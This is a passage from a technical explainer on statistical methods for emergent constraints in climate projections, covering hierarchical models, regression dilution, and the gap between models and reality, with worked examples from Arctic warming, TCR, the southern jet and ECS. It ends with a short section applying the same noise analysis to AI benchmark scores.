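With 16 models and exactly measured responses, there are 24 unknowns: 16 true predictor values, six numbers describing the line, the noise and the ensemble, and two for the Earth. There are more unknowns than models, but the layers of the hierarchy constrain them jointly. For example, the differences between runs of the same model determine $\sigma_u$, which then limits how far each $x_i$ can be from its readings. If every model had only one run, the researcher would have to get the noise variance from elsewhere, as with any other correction.

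### How the fit corrects the slope

Researchers usually fit these models by Gibbs sampling, which starts from rough guesses and updates them in turn:

1. Treat the current guesses of the true values as data, fit a line through them, and draw a random $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$ from the range that this fit allows.
2. Treat that line as known and draw a new true value for each model.
3. Draw new values for the noise variance and for the ensemble's mean and spread.
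4. Repeat thousands of times, discarding the early rounds, which still depend on the starting guesses.

The second step moves each model's point along the predictor axis to the best estimate of its true value. This estimate is a weighted average of the mean of the model's runs, the ensemble average, and the predictor value at which the fitted line equals the model's response.

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{\dfrac{m_i}{\sigma_u^2}\,\bar{w}_i + \dfrac{1}{\sigma_x^2}\,\mu_x + \dfrac{b^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\dfrac{y_i - a}{b}}{\dfrac{m_i}{\sigma_u^2} + \dfrac{1}{\sigma_x^2} + \dfrac{b^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

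In the slope-2 example, the scatter and the true predictor values each have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a model has a single reading of 2 and a response of 3, the line gives a predictor value of 1.5 for that response. The weights are 4 for the reading, 1 for the ensemble average of 0, and 4 for the line's value, so the estimate of its true predictor value is $(8 + 0 + 6)/9 = 1.56$. If the reading of 2 were the average of ten runs, its weight would be 40 and the estimate would be 1.91.

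These shifts undo the horizontal stretching that flattened the OLS line. But a line fitted to the best estimates would be too steep, with a slope of 2.25 in a large ensemble, because averaging pulls the estimates together and reduces their variance to 0.89, compared with 1 for the real values. Gibbs sampling avoids this by drawing each value at random around its best estimate, with a variance of 0.11 to reflect the remaining uncertainty. This brings the total variance back to 1 and the slope to 2.

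### Why the ensemble's spread has to be in the model

The correction depends on the equation for the spread of the true values. If a researcher leaves that equation out and treats every true value as equally plausible before seeing the runs, there is no reason to think that chance raised a high reading, so the model does not adjust it towards the average.

With one run per climate model, the fitted slope in the example is 1.6, the same as from OLS. Because the equation is missing, the hierarchical model in effect treats classical error as Berkson error, with true values scattered around the readings. The inferred true values have a variance of 1.5, larger than the readings' variance of 1.25, even though their actual variance is 1.

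A hierarchical model without this equation can still reproduce a sound OLS prediction, although it doesn't recover the true slope. The estimated scatter variance is 1.16, and the noise in the target's reading adds $1.6^2 \times 0.25 = 0.64$. The total of 1.8 equals the OLS residual variance, which is correct for a target from the same population with the same noise.

### How much extra runs count

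Averaging each climate model's runs and then using OLS gives every model equal weight, whether it has one run or ten. A hierarchical model gives more weight to climate models with more runs, because their true values are better known. In the slope-2 example, the difference between a model's response and the value predicted from its readings has a variance of 1.8 with one run and 1.10 with ten, so a ten-run model's difference gets about 1.6 times the weight of a one-run model's.

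Extra runs have only this modest effect because they do not reduce the residual scatter. If the scatter had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the ten-run model would get about six times the weight. In both cases, it would be wrong to treat the ten runs as ten separate models, because they all share one model's departure from the line.

### From the fit to the prediction

Each sample the researcher keeps contains one plausible combination of line, scatter and noise. To predict the response, the researcher takes one combination, draws a plausible true predictor value for the Earth, finds the height of the line at that value, and adds random scatter. Repeating this for every combination gives a distribution for the response.

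This carries the uncertainty in every estimated quantity into the prediction. Rounds with steep lines tend to have low intercepts, so the two errors partly cancel, as they should. The scatter also varies from round to round, so the prediction allows for how poorly a small ensemble determines the scatter. The $t$ multiplier does the same in the OLS formula.

### Warming in the Arctic

Sansom and colleagues used a hierarchical model to predict winter warming in the Arctic between 1975–2005 and 2069–2099, under a scenario with moderate cuts in emissions. They chose 13 of the more than 40 CMIP5 models, taking at most one from each modelling centre and avoiding shared components where possible. In total, these models had 50 runs of the past and 39 of the future. The number per model ranged from one run of each period to eight past and nine future runs.

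Their line relates each model's true future temperature to its true past temperature. A slope of 1 means that a model's past temperature does not help predict how much it will warm. A slope below 1 means that models with a warmer past warm less, as happens near the edge of the sea ice. Cold models have more ice to lose, and losing it exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight. Using future temperature as the response, instead of warming, also keeps out noise from the past runs.

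Sansom and colleagues gave each model its own noise variance but assumed the variances came from a common distribution. The noise estimate for a model with one run therefore comes from the other models, while the estimate for a model with eight runs depends more on its own runs. For the Earth, they used separate equations for the average climate, the climate that actually occurred with its chance variation, and the measurements of it. They also made the Earth's spread 1.2 times that of a new climate model to allow for discrepancy.

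The model was fitted separately at 2,880 grid points. Around the ice edge, the emergent constraint reduced the standard deviation of the predicted warming by 20% to 30%. It also lowered the expected warming by about 1 °C along most of the ice edge and by up to 3 °C in far northern Canada.

Near Devon Island in northern Canada, the models' average warming was 6.6 °C and the estimated slope was 0.4. The real past climate was an estimated 3.7 °C warmer than the models' average. The constraint therefore changed the expected warming by $(0.4 - 1) \times 3.7 = -2.2$ °C, to about 4.4 °C, and cut its standard deviation from 3.9 to 3.2 °C. The constraint helped much less near Svalbard, where the slope was 1.4 with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.0. It added 1.1 °C to an expected warming of 10.5 °C, but that addition had a range of −1.6 to 4.8 °C.

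The model pulls uncertain observations, such as the sparse ones from the Arctic, towards the ensemble average. This also changed the predicted warming by up to 1 °C compared with using the observations directly.

### The warning about internal variability

Sansom and colleagues warn that ignoring internal variability can bias projections. They show this for an earlier method that averages each model's runs and regresses warming on past temperature. Noise in the past temperature biases the regression slope towards −1, and averaging more runs reduces this bias. For Devon Island, the true slope is about −0.6. If the noise variance of one run were as large as the variance between models, the fitted slope would be −0.80 with one run per model and −0.68 with four. If the noise variance were a tenth as large, the slopes would be −0.64 and −0.61.

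The Arctic is closer to the second case. Internal variability is larger there than in other regions, but the differences between models are much larger. Sansom and colleagues therefore conclude that regression dilution probably did not bias earlier Arctic studies much. Their warning applies to emergent constraints in general, though their Arctic application is a weak example of the problem.

The choice of models mattered more. North of Alaska, their estimated slope was much higher than in a 2013 study by two of them. They traced the difference to four models in the earlier study. Two were far too warm and two far too cold, but all four warmed by similar amounts, which hid the relation among the other models.

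To check the fit, they left out each climate model in turn, predicted its warming from the others, and tested whether the simulated values fell evenly across the predicted distributions. When they withheld only the future runs, two of the 2,880 grid points failed at the 10% level. About 288 should fail by chance even if the statistical model is right, so the low count suggests that the test is very lenient with 13 climate models, each predicted from the others.

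Fitting each point separately also ignores that neighbouring places have similar weather. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) describes a hierarchical model that has the same nesting of runs within climate models but allows noise to be correlated between locations.

### The transient climate response

The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming around the time carbon dioxide doubles if its concentration rises by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. TCR is lower than ECS because the deep ocean is still absorbing heat at that point, and it is more closely related to the warming people have already measured.

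Nijsse, Cox and Williamson (2020) used 127 runs from 26 CMIP6 models in *Emergent constraints on transient climate response (TCR) and equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS)*. Their predictor was the warming between 1975–1985 and 2009–2019. They started in 1975 because the poorly known cooling effect of air pollution changed relatively little after that, while the effect of greenhouse gases kept growing. Averaging over 11 years removed most of the short-term fluctuations.

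Their hierarchical model, for which they cite work by Sansom from 2014, has two main equations:

$$\Delta T_{ij} \sim N(\Delta T_i, \sigma_u^2), \qquad \text{TCR}_i \sim N(a + b\,\Delta T_i, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\Delta T_{ij}$ is the warming in run $j$ of model $i$, and $\Delta T_i$ is that model's true warming. The noise variance is the same for every model. For the Earth, they drew possible true values of the warming from

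$$\Delta T_* \sim N(\Delta T_{\text{obs}},\ \sigma_u^2 + \sigma_{\text{obs}}^2),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{obs}}$ is the standard deviation of four temperature data sets. They then applied the line and added scatter.

The estimated TCR was 1.68 K, with a likely (66%) range of 1.3 to 2.1 K. The 34 CMIP6 models averaged 2.0 K, and the five that exceeded 2.5 K warmed too much after 1975 to match the observations. Using only one model from each modelling centre barely changed the result. The geographical pattern of recent warming may also bias this estimate. Dong, Armour and colleagues found in *Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity and Transient Climate Response biased low in historical simulations* that a related method, based on the planet's energy budget, underestimated the TCR of eight CMIP6 models by 12%.

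The same calculation with CMIP5 models gave a central estimate within 0.1 K of the CMIP6 one and a narrower likely range of 1.27 to 1.88 K. Nijsse and colleagues explain that the CMIP5 range is narrower mostly because internal variability is 42% larger in CMIP6. The method uses the models' variability to estimate the noise in the Earth's observed warming, so the larger fluctuations in CMIP6 increase the uncertainty assigned to that warming, even though the Earth's own variability has not changed.

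### Testing other regression methods on TCR

Nijsse and colleagues repeated the calculation with OLS on one run per model, OLS on the average of each model's runs, and orthogonal regression. Both OLS versions gave results very similar to the hierarchical model's, while orthogonal regression gave a somewhat lower TCR. Orthogonal regression can make the line too steep, and because the observed warming is below the models' average, a steeper line predicts a lower TCR.

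The results may agree because 11-year averages leave little noise to correct, or because the hierarchical model did not correct much. Nijsse and colleagues list priors for the intercept, slope, scatter and noise, but no distribution for the true warmings across models. If their code also left out this distribution, single-run models would have diluted the slope much as they do in OLS. The extra weight on models with many runs would have reduced this dilution but not removed it.

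*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) updated the constraint with temperatures up to 2024. Using one run from each of 31 models, it estimated a TCR of 1.81 K, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 K. The results hardly changed across 10,000 random choices of runs.

Repeating the analysis with one randomly chosen run per model shows that the result does not depend on a lucky choice of runs, but it can't rule out dilution. Every random choice contains one noisy run per model, so each flattens the slope by about the same amount on average.

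Noise in the models' warming probably has little effect on the TCR estimate. An OLS line through the 31 warmings and TCRs that Boardman and colleagues list has a slope of 1.46 and a residual standard deviation of 0.30 K. On this line, a TCR of 1.81 K corresponds to an observed warming about 0.11 K below the models' average. Even if noise made up a fifth of the variance in the models' warming, correcting the slope to 1.83 would lower the estimate by only 0.04 K. The published range implies a total standard deviation of about 0.32 K, and nearly nine-tenths of that variance comes from scatter around the line.

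### Three methods on the southern jet stream

Simpson and colleagues compared OLS, total least squares (which weights both horizontal and vertical noise) and a hierarchical model. Unlike the hierarchical model for TCR, theirs includes a distribution for the true predictor values, allows for noise in the response, and lets the noise in the predictor and response be correlated.

The correlation matters for the Southern Hemisphere jet stream because the predictor is the jet's past latitude and the response is its future latitude minus its past latitude. The two therefore share errors, as past temperature and warming do in the Arctic.

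The table gives the predicted shift caused by greenhouse gases, excluding internal variability in the future climate. The models' average shift was 1.81° towards the pole.

| Method | Mean shift towards the pole | 95% interval | Chance of a smaller poleward shift than the models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.35° | 2.8° poleward to 2.2° equatorward | 88.5% |
| Total least squares | 0.38° | 3.0° poleward to 2.2° equatorward | 86.5% |
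| Hierarchical model | 0.48° | 3.3° poleward to 2.3° equatorward | 83.4% |

All three methods move the prediction most of the way from 1.81° to zero. Their predictions differ by at most 0.13°, about a tenth of the standard deviation implied by any of the intervals.

The hierarchical estimate is the closest to the models' average, as we would expect from removing the shared error. That error pulls the fitted slope towards −1, so if the true slope is shallower, removing the error flattens the line and moves the prediction back towards the average.

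The methods also gave very similar estimates of how much of the variance in the shift the relation explains. However, the hierarchical model attributed less of the remaining variance to internal variability and more to real differences between models, because it accounted for the correlated errors.

A second constraint, on winter winds over the southwestern United States, gave similar results. The CMIP5 models predicted an average change of −2.19 metres per second, where a negative number means a stronger wind from the north. The constrained estimates were −1.17 with OLS, −1.16 with total least squares and −1.04 with the hierarchical model.

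Simpson and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model in principle because it handles correlated errors and separates the sources of uncertainty more clearly, but they conclude that OLS or total least squares was adequate for these constraints. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the regression line and its uncertainty, and that uncertainty contributed less to the final range than residual scatter and the internal variability of the response did. They add that the simpler methods might be inadequate where uncertainty in the line matters more.

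### When the choice of method matters

The hierarchical model is most useful when the relation has little scatter, the models' readings are noisy, and the target's reading is more precise than theirs. The next table shows this for the slope-2 example, with a large ensemble, one run per model, and an exact reading for the target. The noise stays the same while the scatter shrinks.

| SD of residual scatter | OLS 90% interval | Hierarchical 90% interval | OLS coverage at a reading of 4 |
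|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.2 | ±1.6 | 73% |
| 0.5 | ±1.7 | ±0.8 | 57% |
| 0.2 | ±1.5 | ±0.3 | 32% |

When the scatter is large, the OLS interval is about a third wider than necessary. When the scatter is small, it is more than four times as wide as necessary, because most of what OLS treats as scatter is noise in the models' readings, and an exactly measured target has no such noise. Even at that width, it misses most responses at a reading of 4 because the flattened line puts the interval's centre too low. The hierarchical interval keeps its 90% coverage if its equations are right.

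If the target comes from the same population and its reading is as noisy as the models', the advantage disappears. With a large ensemble, OLS and the hierarchical model then give predictions with the same centre and width, however small the scatter is. Only a better measurement of the target, for example from a longer record, can then narrow the prediction. A hierarchical model can use the better measurement immediately, whereas an OLS line fitted to noisy single runs still discounts the reading as if it were as noisy as before.

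## Prior assumptions and the gap between models and reality

Researchers have to assume which values of ECS were plausible before anyone looked at the observation, and whether the Earth follows the same regression line as the models. Repeated runs can measure the noise in a climate model's predictor, but they cannot establish either assumption. These assumptions can change the final ECS range more than the choice between OLS and a hierarchical model does.

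### Regressing the observation on climate sensitivity

An OLS constraint predicts ECS from the observable quantity. Renoult and colleagues reverse the roles and fit

$$x = c + k y + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is ECS, $x$ is the change in tropical temperature during the last ice age, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed scatter. This order follows the physics, since a planet's sensitivity helps determine how much it cools. For each trial value of ECS, the line gives a distribution for the cooling. The height of that distribution at the observed cooling, after allowing for observational error, is the likelihood of that ECS. Bayes' theorem combines the likelihood with a prior:

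$$p(y \mid z) \propto p(z \mid y)\, p(y).$$

This prior describes beliefs about ECS itself, so researchers can base it on unrelated evidence about ECS. The earlier choice between a flat prior and the models' spread concerned the true predictor value.

The two directions give different answers from the same points. Suppose the ensemble is large, everything is normally distributed, and the observation $z$ is exact. OLS then gives

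$$\text{centre} = \mu_y + r\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}(z - \mu_x), \qquad \text{SD} = \sigma_y\sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation across the models. The reversed line with a flat prior on the response gives

$$\text{centre} = \mu_y + \frac{1}{r}\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}(z - \mu_x), \qquad \text{SD} = \frac{\sigma_y\sqrt{1 - r^2}}{|r|}.$$

The table shows the width of each interval as a multiple of the models' own spread in the response.

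| Correlation | OLS | Reversed line, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.18 |
| 0 | 1.00 | Unlimited |

As the correlation weakens, the OLS line flattens and predicts roughly the models' average response, with roughly the models' spread, whatever the observation. The reversed line also flattens, but this widens the range. If the predicted cooling is the same for every value of ECS, the observation provides no information about which value is right, and only the prior limits the range.

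OLS therefore contains an unstated prior. The reversed line, with the models' own distribution of responses as the prior, gives exactly the same centre and standard deviation as OLS. In the slope-2 example with a noise-free predictor, OLS predicts 4.0 from a reading of 2, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 5.6. The reversed line with a flat prior gives 5.0, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 6.8. Replacing the flat prior with the models' distribution gives the OLS prediction and interval again.

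Renoult and colleagues call the tighter OLS ranges an artefact of the flatter line. Given this equivalence, the ranges look more like the result of assuming that the Earth's ECS is a typical draw from the models' values. They are reasonable if that assumption holds and overconfident if it does not.

The way models are selected for an ensemble can favour one direction of regression. If modelling groups discard versions with extreme ECS, the OLS line flattens, but the reversed line keeps its slope on average. Halving the variance of ECS in this way would lower the OLS slope in the example from 2 to 1.67 and leave $k$ at 0.4. If groups discard versions that match past observations badly, OLS keeps its slope and the reversed line becomes too flat. Noise in the predictor doesn't change the reversed slope, because the predictor is now on the vertical axis, but noise in the models' ECS values would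 flatten it. Renoult and colleagues ignored both kinds of noise because they judged them too small to matter.

### Estimates from the last ice age and the Pliocene

The simulations came from the Paleoclimate Modelling Intercomparison Project (PMIP), in which groups run climate models under past conditions. Renoult and colleagues used models from PMIP's second, third and fourth phases for the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age. They also used simulations of the mid-Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago with high greenhouse gas levels. The tropical ocean was then an estimated 0.8 K warmer than before industrialisation, with a 5–95% error of ±1.6 K.

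Their main prior for ECS was a Cauchy distribution, which has a long tail. It peaked at 2.5 K, excluded negative values, and had a 5–95% range of 0.5 to 28.7 K. For the ice age regression line, they gave the slope a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, because energy arguments suggest that the tropics cooled by about as much as the globe would warm from doubled carbon dioxide. They gave the intercept a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 K, because a planet that hardly responds to carbon dioxide should also hardly respond to other influences.

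| Evidence | Number of models | Central ECS (K) | 5–95% range (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Glacial Maximum, all models | 18 | 2.7 | 0.6–5.2 |
| Mid-Pliocene, all models | 14 | 2.3 | 0.5–4.4 |
| Last Glacial Maximum, latest version of each model | 11 | 2.7 | 0.7–5.2 |
| Mid-Pliocene, latest version of each model | 11 | 2.3 | 0.4–4.5 |
| Both periods, latest versions | – | 2.5 | 0.8–4.0 |

The journal later attached a corrigendum to the paper. *Causes of the weak emergent constraint on climate sensitivity* (Renoult, Sagoo and colleagues, 2023) still quotes the ranges of 0.6–5.2 K and 0.5–4.4 K.

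OLS gave narrower ranges in most of the comparisons, mainly because its lower limits were higher.

| Ensemble | OLS range (K) | Bayesian range (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Ice age, second and third phases | 1.4–4.6 | 0.7–4.8 |
| Ice age, third phase only | 1.3–5.6 | 0.7–5.5 |
| Mid-Pliocene, first set of simulations | 1.3–4.2 | 0.5–5.0 |

The Bayesian lower limits are close to the prior's own lower limit of 0.5 K, so these simulations provide little information about how low ECS could be. The OLS lower limits are higher, in large part because few of the models have an ECS below 2 K. For the second phase alone, where the correlation was fairly strong, the Bayesian range was 1.0 to 4.5 K and the OLS range was similar.

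The third phase shows how much the priors on the regression line can matter. Renoult and colleagues found no correlation among these models, and explain that the Bayesian estimate then reverts to the prior. But the upper limit was 5.5 K, far below the prior's 28.7 K. The intercept's prior probably explains much of the difference. For eight of these models, the 2023 paper lists an average ECS of 3.45 K and an average tropical ocean cooling of 2.2 K. The slope across the eight is about −0.03, but a line from the origin to their average point has a slope of −0.64. A prior that keeps the line near the origin therefore creates a relation that the models do not show. The physical argument for that prior is reasonable, but the resulting limit depends on that argument and hardly at all on the correlation.

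The prior on ECS mattered less, provided that it wasn't flat. The next table gives the ice-age ranges.

| Prior on ECS | Prior 5–95% range (K) | Second phase (K) | Second and third phases (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 0.5–28.7 | 1.0–4.5 | 0.7–4.8 |
| Gamma | 0.7–9.5 | 1.0–4.5 | 0.9–4.8 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10 K | 0.5–9.5 | 0.8–5.0 | 0.6–5.4 |

The uniform prior gives an ECS of 9 K the same weight as one of 3 K, which raises the upper limit by about 0.5 K. Changing the mean of the slope's prior to −0.5 or −2 moves the limits by only about 0.2 K.

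To combine the two periods, Renoult and colleagues used the ice-age result as the prior for the Pliocene calculation, which treats the errors in the two estimates as independent. They argue that this is plausible because the geological evidence differs and the ice sheets matter mainly in one of the periods, but they note that some models appear in both ensembles. The assumption matters because combining two equally uncertain estimates reduces the standard deviation by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

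Williamson and Sansom warn against combining constraints more crudely, by averaging published intervals or giving extra weight to those that overlap. Each interval assumes that ECS scatters randomly around the line for its own predictor, and these assumptions can contradict one another.

### A separate line for the real climate

Most of the methods so far treat the Earth as one more model from the ensemble, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Under this assumption, the Earth and a model with the same predictor value have the same expected response.

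Williamson and Sansom relax the assumption by giving reality its own intercept, slope and scatter:

$$y_* \sim N(a_* + b_* x_*,\ \sigma_*^2), \qquad (a_*, b_*) \sim N\big((a, b),\ \Sigma\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ sets how far the real intercept and slope may be from the models' values. The real scatter, $\sigma_*$, follows a normal distribution centred on the models' scatter, $\sigma$, with any negative values made positive. If $\Sigma$ is zero and $\sigma_*$ equals $\sigma$, the result is the usual emergent constraint.

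A slope for reality is an odd idea, because there is only one Earth and one point cannot define a line. Williamson and Sansom suggest imagining the line that researchers would find after improving the models generation after generation. Researchers can then judge roughly how large $\Sigma$ should be from how much a constraint could change in the next generation.

By this test, the temperature-variability constraint of Cox and colleagues does badly, because the relation almost vanished between CMIP5 and CMIP6.

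### Turning confidence into a variance

Few scientists could state a covariance matrix for the difference between models and reality. Williamson and Sansom instead ask how confident they are that the relation holds in the real world, using the IPCC's terms: virtually certain (99%), very likely (90%) or likely (66%). For a confidence of $1 - \alpha$, they set the probability that the real slope has the wrong sign to $\alpha/2$. The extra variance of the slope follows:

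$$\text{extra variance} = \left(\frac{b}{q}\right)^2 - s_b^2, \qquad q = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha/2).$$

Here $s_b$ is the standard error of the slope across the models, and $q$ is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of $\alpha/2$ in one tail. The Cox constraint has a slope of 12.06 with a standard error of 2.62. "Likely" gives $q = 0.954$, so the total standard deviation of the real slope is $12.06/0.954 = 12.6$. The extra variance is $159.7 - 6.9 = 153$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 12.4.

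Similar rules set the priors for the real intercept and scatter. A flat line should predict the value that scientists would expect without the constraint, here 3 K, so the real intercept exceeds 3 K with probability $\alpha/2$. The real scatter has the same probability of exceeding 1.5 K, the standard deviation inferred from the IPCC's old range of 1.5 to 4.5 K. The correlation between intercept and slope stays at −0.95, as in the models.

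| Confidence in the relation | Chance that the real slope is positive | SD of the real slope | 66% range for ECS (K) | 90% range for ECS (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discrepancy allowed | Nearly 100% | 2.6 | 2.20–3.41 | 1.7–3.9 |
| Virtually certain | 99.5% | 4.7 | 2.17–3.43 | 1.55–4.05 |
| Very likely | 95% | 7.3 | 2.08–3.51 | 1.33–4.26 |
| Likely | 83% | 12.6 | 1.80–3.76 | 0.80–4.79 |
| Coin flip | 75% | 17.9 | 1.53–4.06 | 0.31–5.27 |

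The preprint gave 66% ranges of 2.19–3.43 K for "virtually certain" and 1.81–3.79 K for "likely". The small differences are about as large as random sampling would produce.

The labels overstate the doubt in the calculation. The rule puts only half of the remaining probability on a slope of the wrong sign, so a scientist who chooses "likely" (66%) gets a model with an 83% chance of a positive slope, and one who chooses "coin flip" gets a 75% chance. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the relation has the wrong sign would need a much larger variance than "likely" provides.

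The formula also makes the total uncertainty of the slope equal to $b/q$, however precisely the ensemble determines the slope. This makes sense when the uncertainty is meant to cover differences between models and reality, because adding more models that lack the same process would not make the relation more trustworthy.

### Where the extra width comes from

Virtual certainty widens the 66% range by only 4%, but "likely" widens it by about 60%. The rules for "likely" give a total standard deviation of roughly 1.3 K, about twice the original 0.64 K. The enlarged scatter accounts for nearly three-quarters of this variance, and uncertainty in the line for about a fifth. So most of the extra width comes from the allowance for scatter, which depends on how uncertain scientists already were about ECS.

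The line adds little uncertainty considering how uncertain its slope has become. A steeper line has a lower intercept, and the rules make the possible lines cross near the point where the fitted line reaches 3 K, at $\Psi = 0.147$. This is close to the Earth's value of 0.13, so the height of the line there is uncertain by only about 0.6 K.

The central estimate stays at 2.8 K at every level of confidence. The real intercept and slope are centred on the models' values, so the expected height of the line is still $1.23 + 12.06 \times 0.13$. The allowance widens the uncertainty equally above and below this estimate.

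This is harmless for the Cox constraint, because scientists without it would have guessed about 3 K anyway. It matters more for Sherwood and colleagues' 2014 constraint, which is based on how air mixes in the lower atmosphere. Its 66% range is 3.59 to 5.02 K with no discrepancy and 2.61 to 6.04 K with the "likely" discrepancy, both centred on 4.3 K. But a scientist with serious doubts about the relation should move toward the estimate they would make without it. If the relation has a 66% chance of being informative, and 3 K is the best guess otherwise, the weighted average is $0.66 \times 4.3 + 0.34 \times 3 = 3.9$ K.

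Williamson and Sansom acknowledge that the level of confidence does not change the centre. They conclude that nobody should use their procedure for a relation found only by searching the models' output, even at the lowest confidence setting.

### How large the allowance should be

The size of the allowance depends on judgement. Williamson and Sansom decline to choose a confidence level for the Cox constraint because, they say, they are not physicists. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that calibrating such a model would remain partly subjective even in an ideal case.

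Sansom and colleagues made the Earth's spread 1.2 times that of a new model in their Arctic study, while Renoult and colleagues tried doubling the scatter, which they considered a rather large allowance. These choices cover about the same range as the confidence levels in the Cox constraint, where the effective scatter is about 1.2 times the models' scatter with "virtually certain" and 1.8 times with "likely".

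Doubling the scatter widened the ECS range from 0.7–4.8 K to 0.5–5.8 K for the ice-age ensemble of second- and third-phase models, and from 0.5–5.0 K to 0.5–5.4 K for the first set of Pliocene simulations. The lower limits hardly changed because the prior already determined most of them.

Stating the allowance is still better than leaving it at zero, which is also a judgement and the hardest one to defend. A stated allowance lets readers see how much of a range comes from the models and how much from an opinion about them, and replace that opinion with their own.

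### A bias shared by all the models

Constraints based on recent warming can mislead if many models have the same error in the relation between past and future trends. This was the one danger Sanderson and colleagues saw in these constraints, which otherwise seemed unusually safe. They put them in a class where the predictor and the response are both warming caused by rising greenhouse gases, so the result depends little on how each model simulates particular processes. *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints* (Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the danger is real.

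They first reproduced the standard result. Across 59 CMIP5 and CMIP6 models, the correlation between ECS and the warming rate from 1981 to 2014 was 0.68. The observed rate of 0.18 °C per decade gave an ECS of 2.7 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.5 to 3.9 °C. The IPCC relied heavily on such constraints when it lowered its upper limits for ECS and TCR in 2021.

The western tropical Pacific was observed to warm strongly while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled. The models produced more even warming, with somewhat more in the eastern Pacific and at high latitudes. Warming in the western Pacific helps the planet shed heat, whereas warming in the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean sets off changes that trap more of it. The observed pattern therefore slowed global warming.

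The effect follows from the planet's energy balance. If $F$ is the heating from greenhouse gases and other causes, $\lambda$ measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat, and $\kappa$ measures how efficiently the deep ocean absorbs heat, then

$$\frac{dT}{dt} \approx \frac{dF/dt}{\lambda + \kappa}.$$

The effective climate sensitivity is $Q_{2\times}/\lambda$, using the $\lambda$ of recent decades. ECS uses the $\lambda$ that would apply after the climate had settled. The two sensitivities are nearly equal in the models, because the models' recent and long-term warming patterns are similar. That similarity creates the correlation behind the constraint, and it need not hold for the Earth.

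Armour and colleagues tested this with eight models for which they could calculate $\lambda$. They used simulations of only the atmospheric part of each model, with the observed sea temperatures and sea ice imposed. Effective sensitivity in these simulations averaged 2.1 °C and ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 °C. Three models with low ECS were about as sensitive as in their ordinary simulations, but the other five were much less sensitive. Armour and colleagues then estimated how fast each complete model would have warmed with the observed pattern. The warming rate fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.09 °C per decade, depending on the method, with the largest reductions in the models with high ECS. All eight adjusted rates were close to the observed rate and had little correlation with ECS.

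The corrected rates cover only eight models and are estimates, not output from complete simulations. Armour and colleagues therefore also examined simulations from earlier papers, in which members of the same team had pushed one complete model toward the observed pattern by adjusting its southern winds or adding Antarctic meltwater. The model's effective sensitivity and warming rate both fell. It remains unclear whether models with a very high ECS can produce the observed pattern at all. If they cannot, recent warming may still be some evidence against them.

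Correcting for noise in the predictor does not remove this bias. Armour and colleagues used Deming regression to calculate $\lambda$ because temperature fluctuations would have flattened an ordinary regression slope. But even a perfectly estimated relation across the models would still be based on the wrong warming pattern. The TCR constraint of Nijsse and colleagues has the same weakness, even though its hierarchical model used many runs.

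Widening the interval only partly solves the problem. Suppose the estimate of 2.7 °C were too low by a hypothetical 0.8 °C, but the 90% range of 1.5 to 3.9 °C had the right width. That range would contain the true ECS about 70% of the time. Widening it equally at both ends, to about 1.0–4.4 °C, would restore 90% coverage, but almost every miss would be above the range, and the lower limit would fall needlessly. Shifting the original range to 2.3–4.7 °C would restore coverage without widening it.

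Williamson and Sansom's framework allows such a shift. If scientists knew that a missing process made every model underestimate ECS by 2 K, they could raise the mean of the real-world intercept by 2 K. A constant shift would be wrong here because the warming correction grows with ECS. A researcher would also have to change the slope, but the corrected models show so little correlation that they barely constrain it.

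Armour and colleagues conclude that the published constraints may still give useful lower limits, but that evidence against a high ECS must come from other sources, such as ancient climates. Constraints from ancient climates also have discrepancies. Renoult, Sagoo and colleagues (2023) report that feedbacks can differ between cold and warm climates and that models respond differently to the ice sheets. When Renoult and colleagues doubled the scatter for the latest version of each ice-age model, the upper limit for ECS rose from 5.2 to 6.3 K.

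## Measurement noise in AI benchmark scores

Correcting a line fitted to benchmark scores requires an estimate of how noisy the scores are. Part of the error in a score acts like the weather noise in $\Psi$ and flattens the line. Other parts move every model's score together or favour some models over others. We can write the score of model $m$ as

$$w_m = x_m + s + u_m + d_m.$$

The true score, $x_m$, is the average the model would get over all similar questions and many runs.

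The shared error, $s$, moves every model's point sideways by the same distance, so it changes neither the slope nor the prediction for a target scored on the same test. But if the target was scored on a version 3 points easier, a line with slope $b$ would overpredict its response by $3b$.

The random error, $u_m$, varies between models and is unrelated to their ability. This is the classical noise that causes ordinary dilution.

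The systematic error, $d_m$, also varies between models, but it follows a pattern. For example, it may be larger for newer models. It can bend, stretch or shift the relation.

| Source | Shared error | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of questions | The set is unusually hard | Some questions happen to suit one model | – |
| Repeated runs | – | The model answers differently each time | – |
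| Prompt and tools | The set-up lowers every score | The set-up happens to suit one model | Some developers tune the tools for their own models |
| Grading | The answer key is wrong | The grader misreads an unusual format | A judge prefers one model's style |
| Questions seen in training | – | – | Some models have seen more of them |

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, its score has the binomial standard error

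$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

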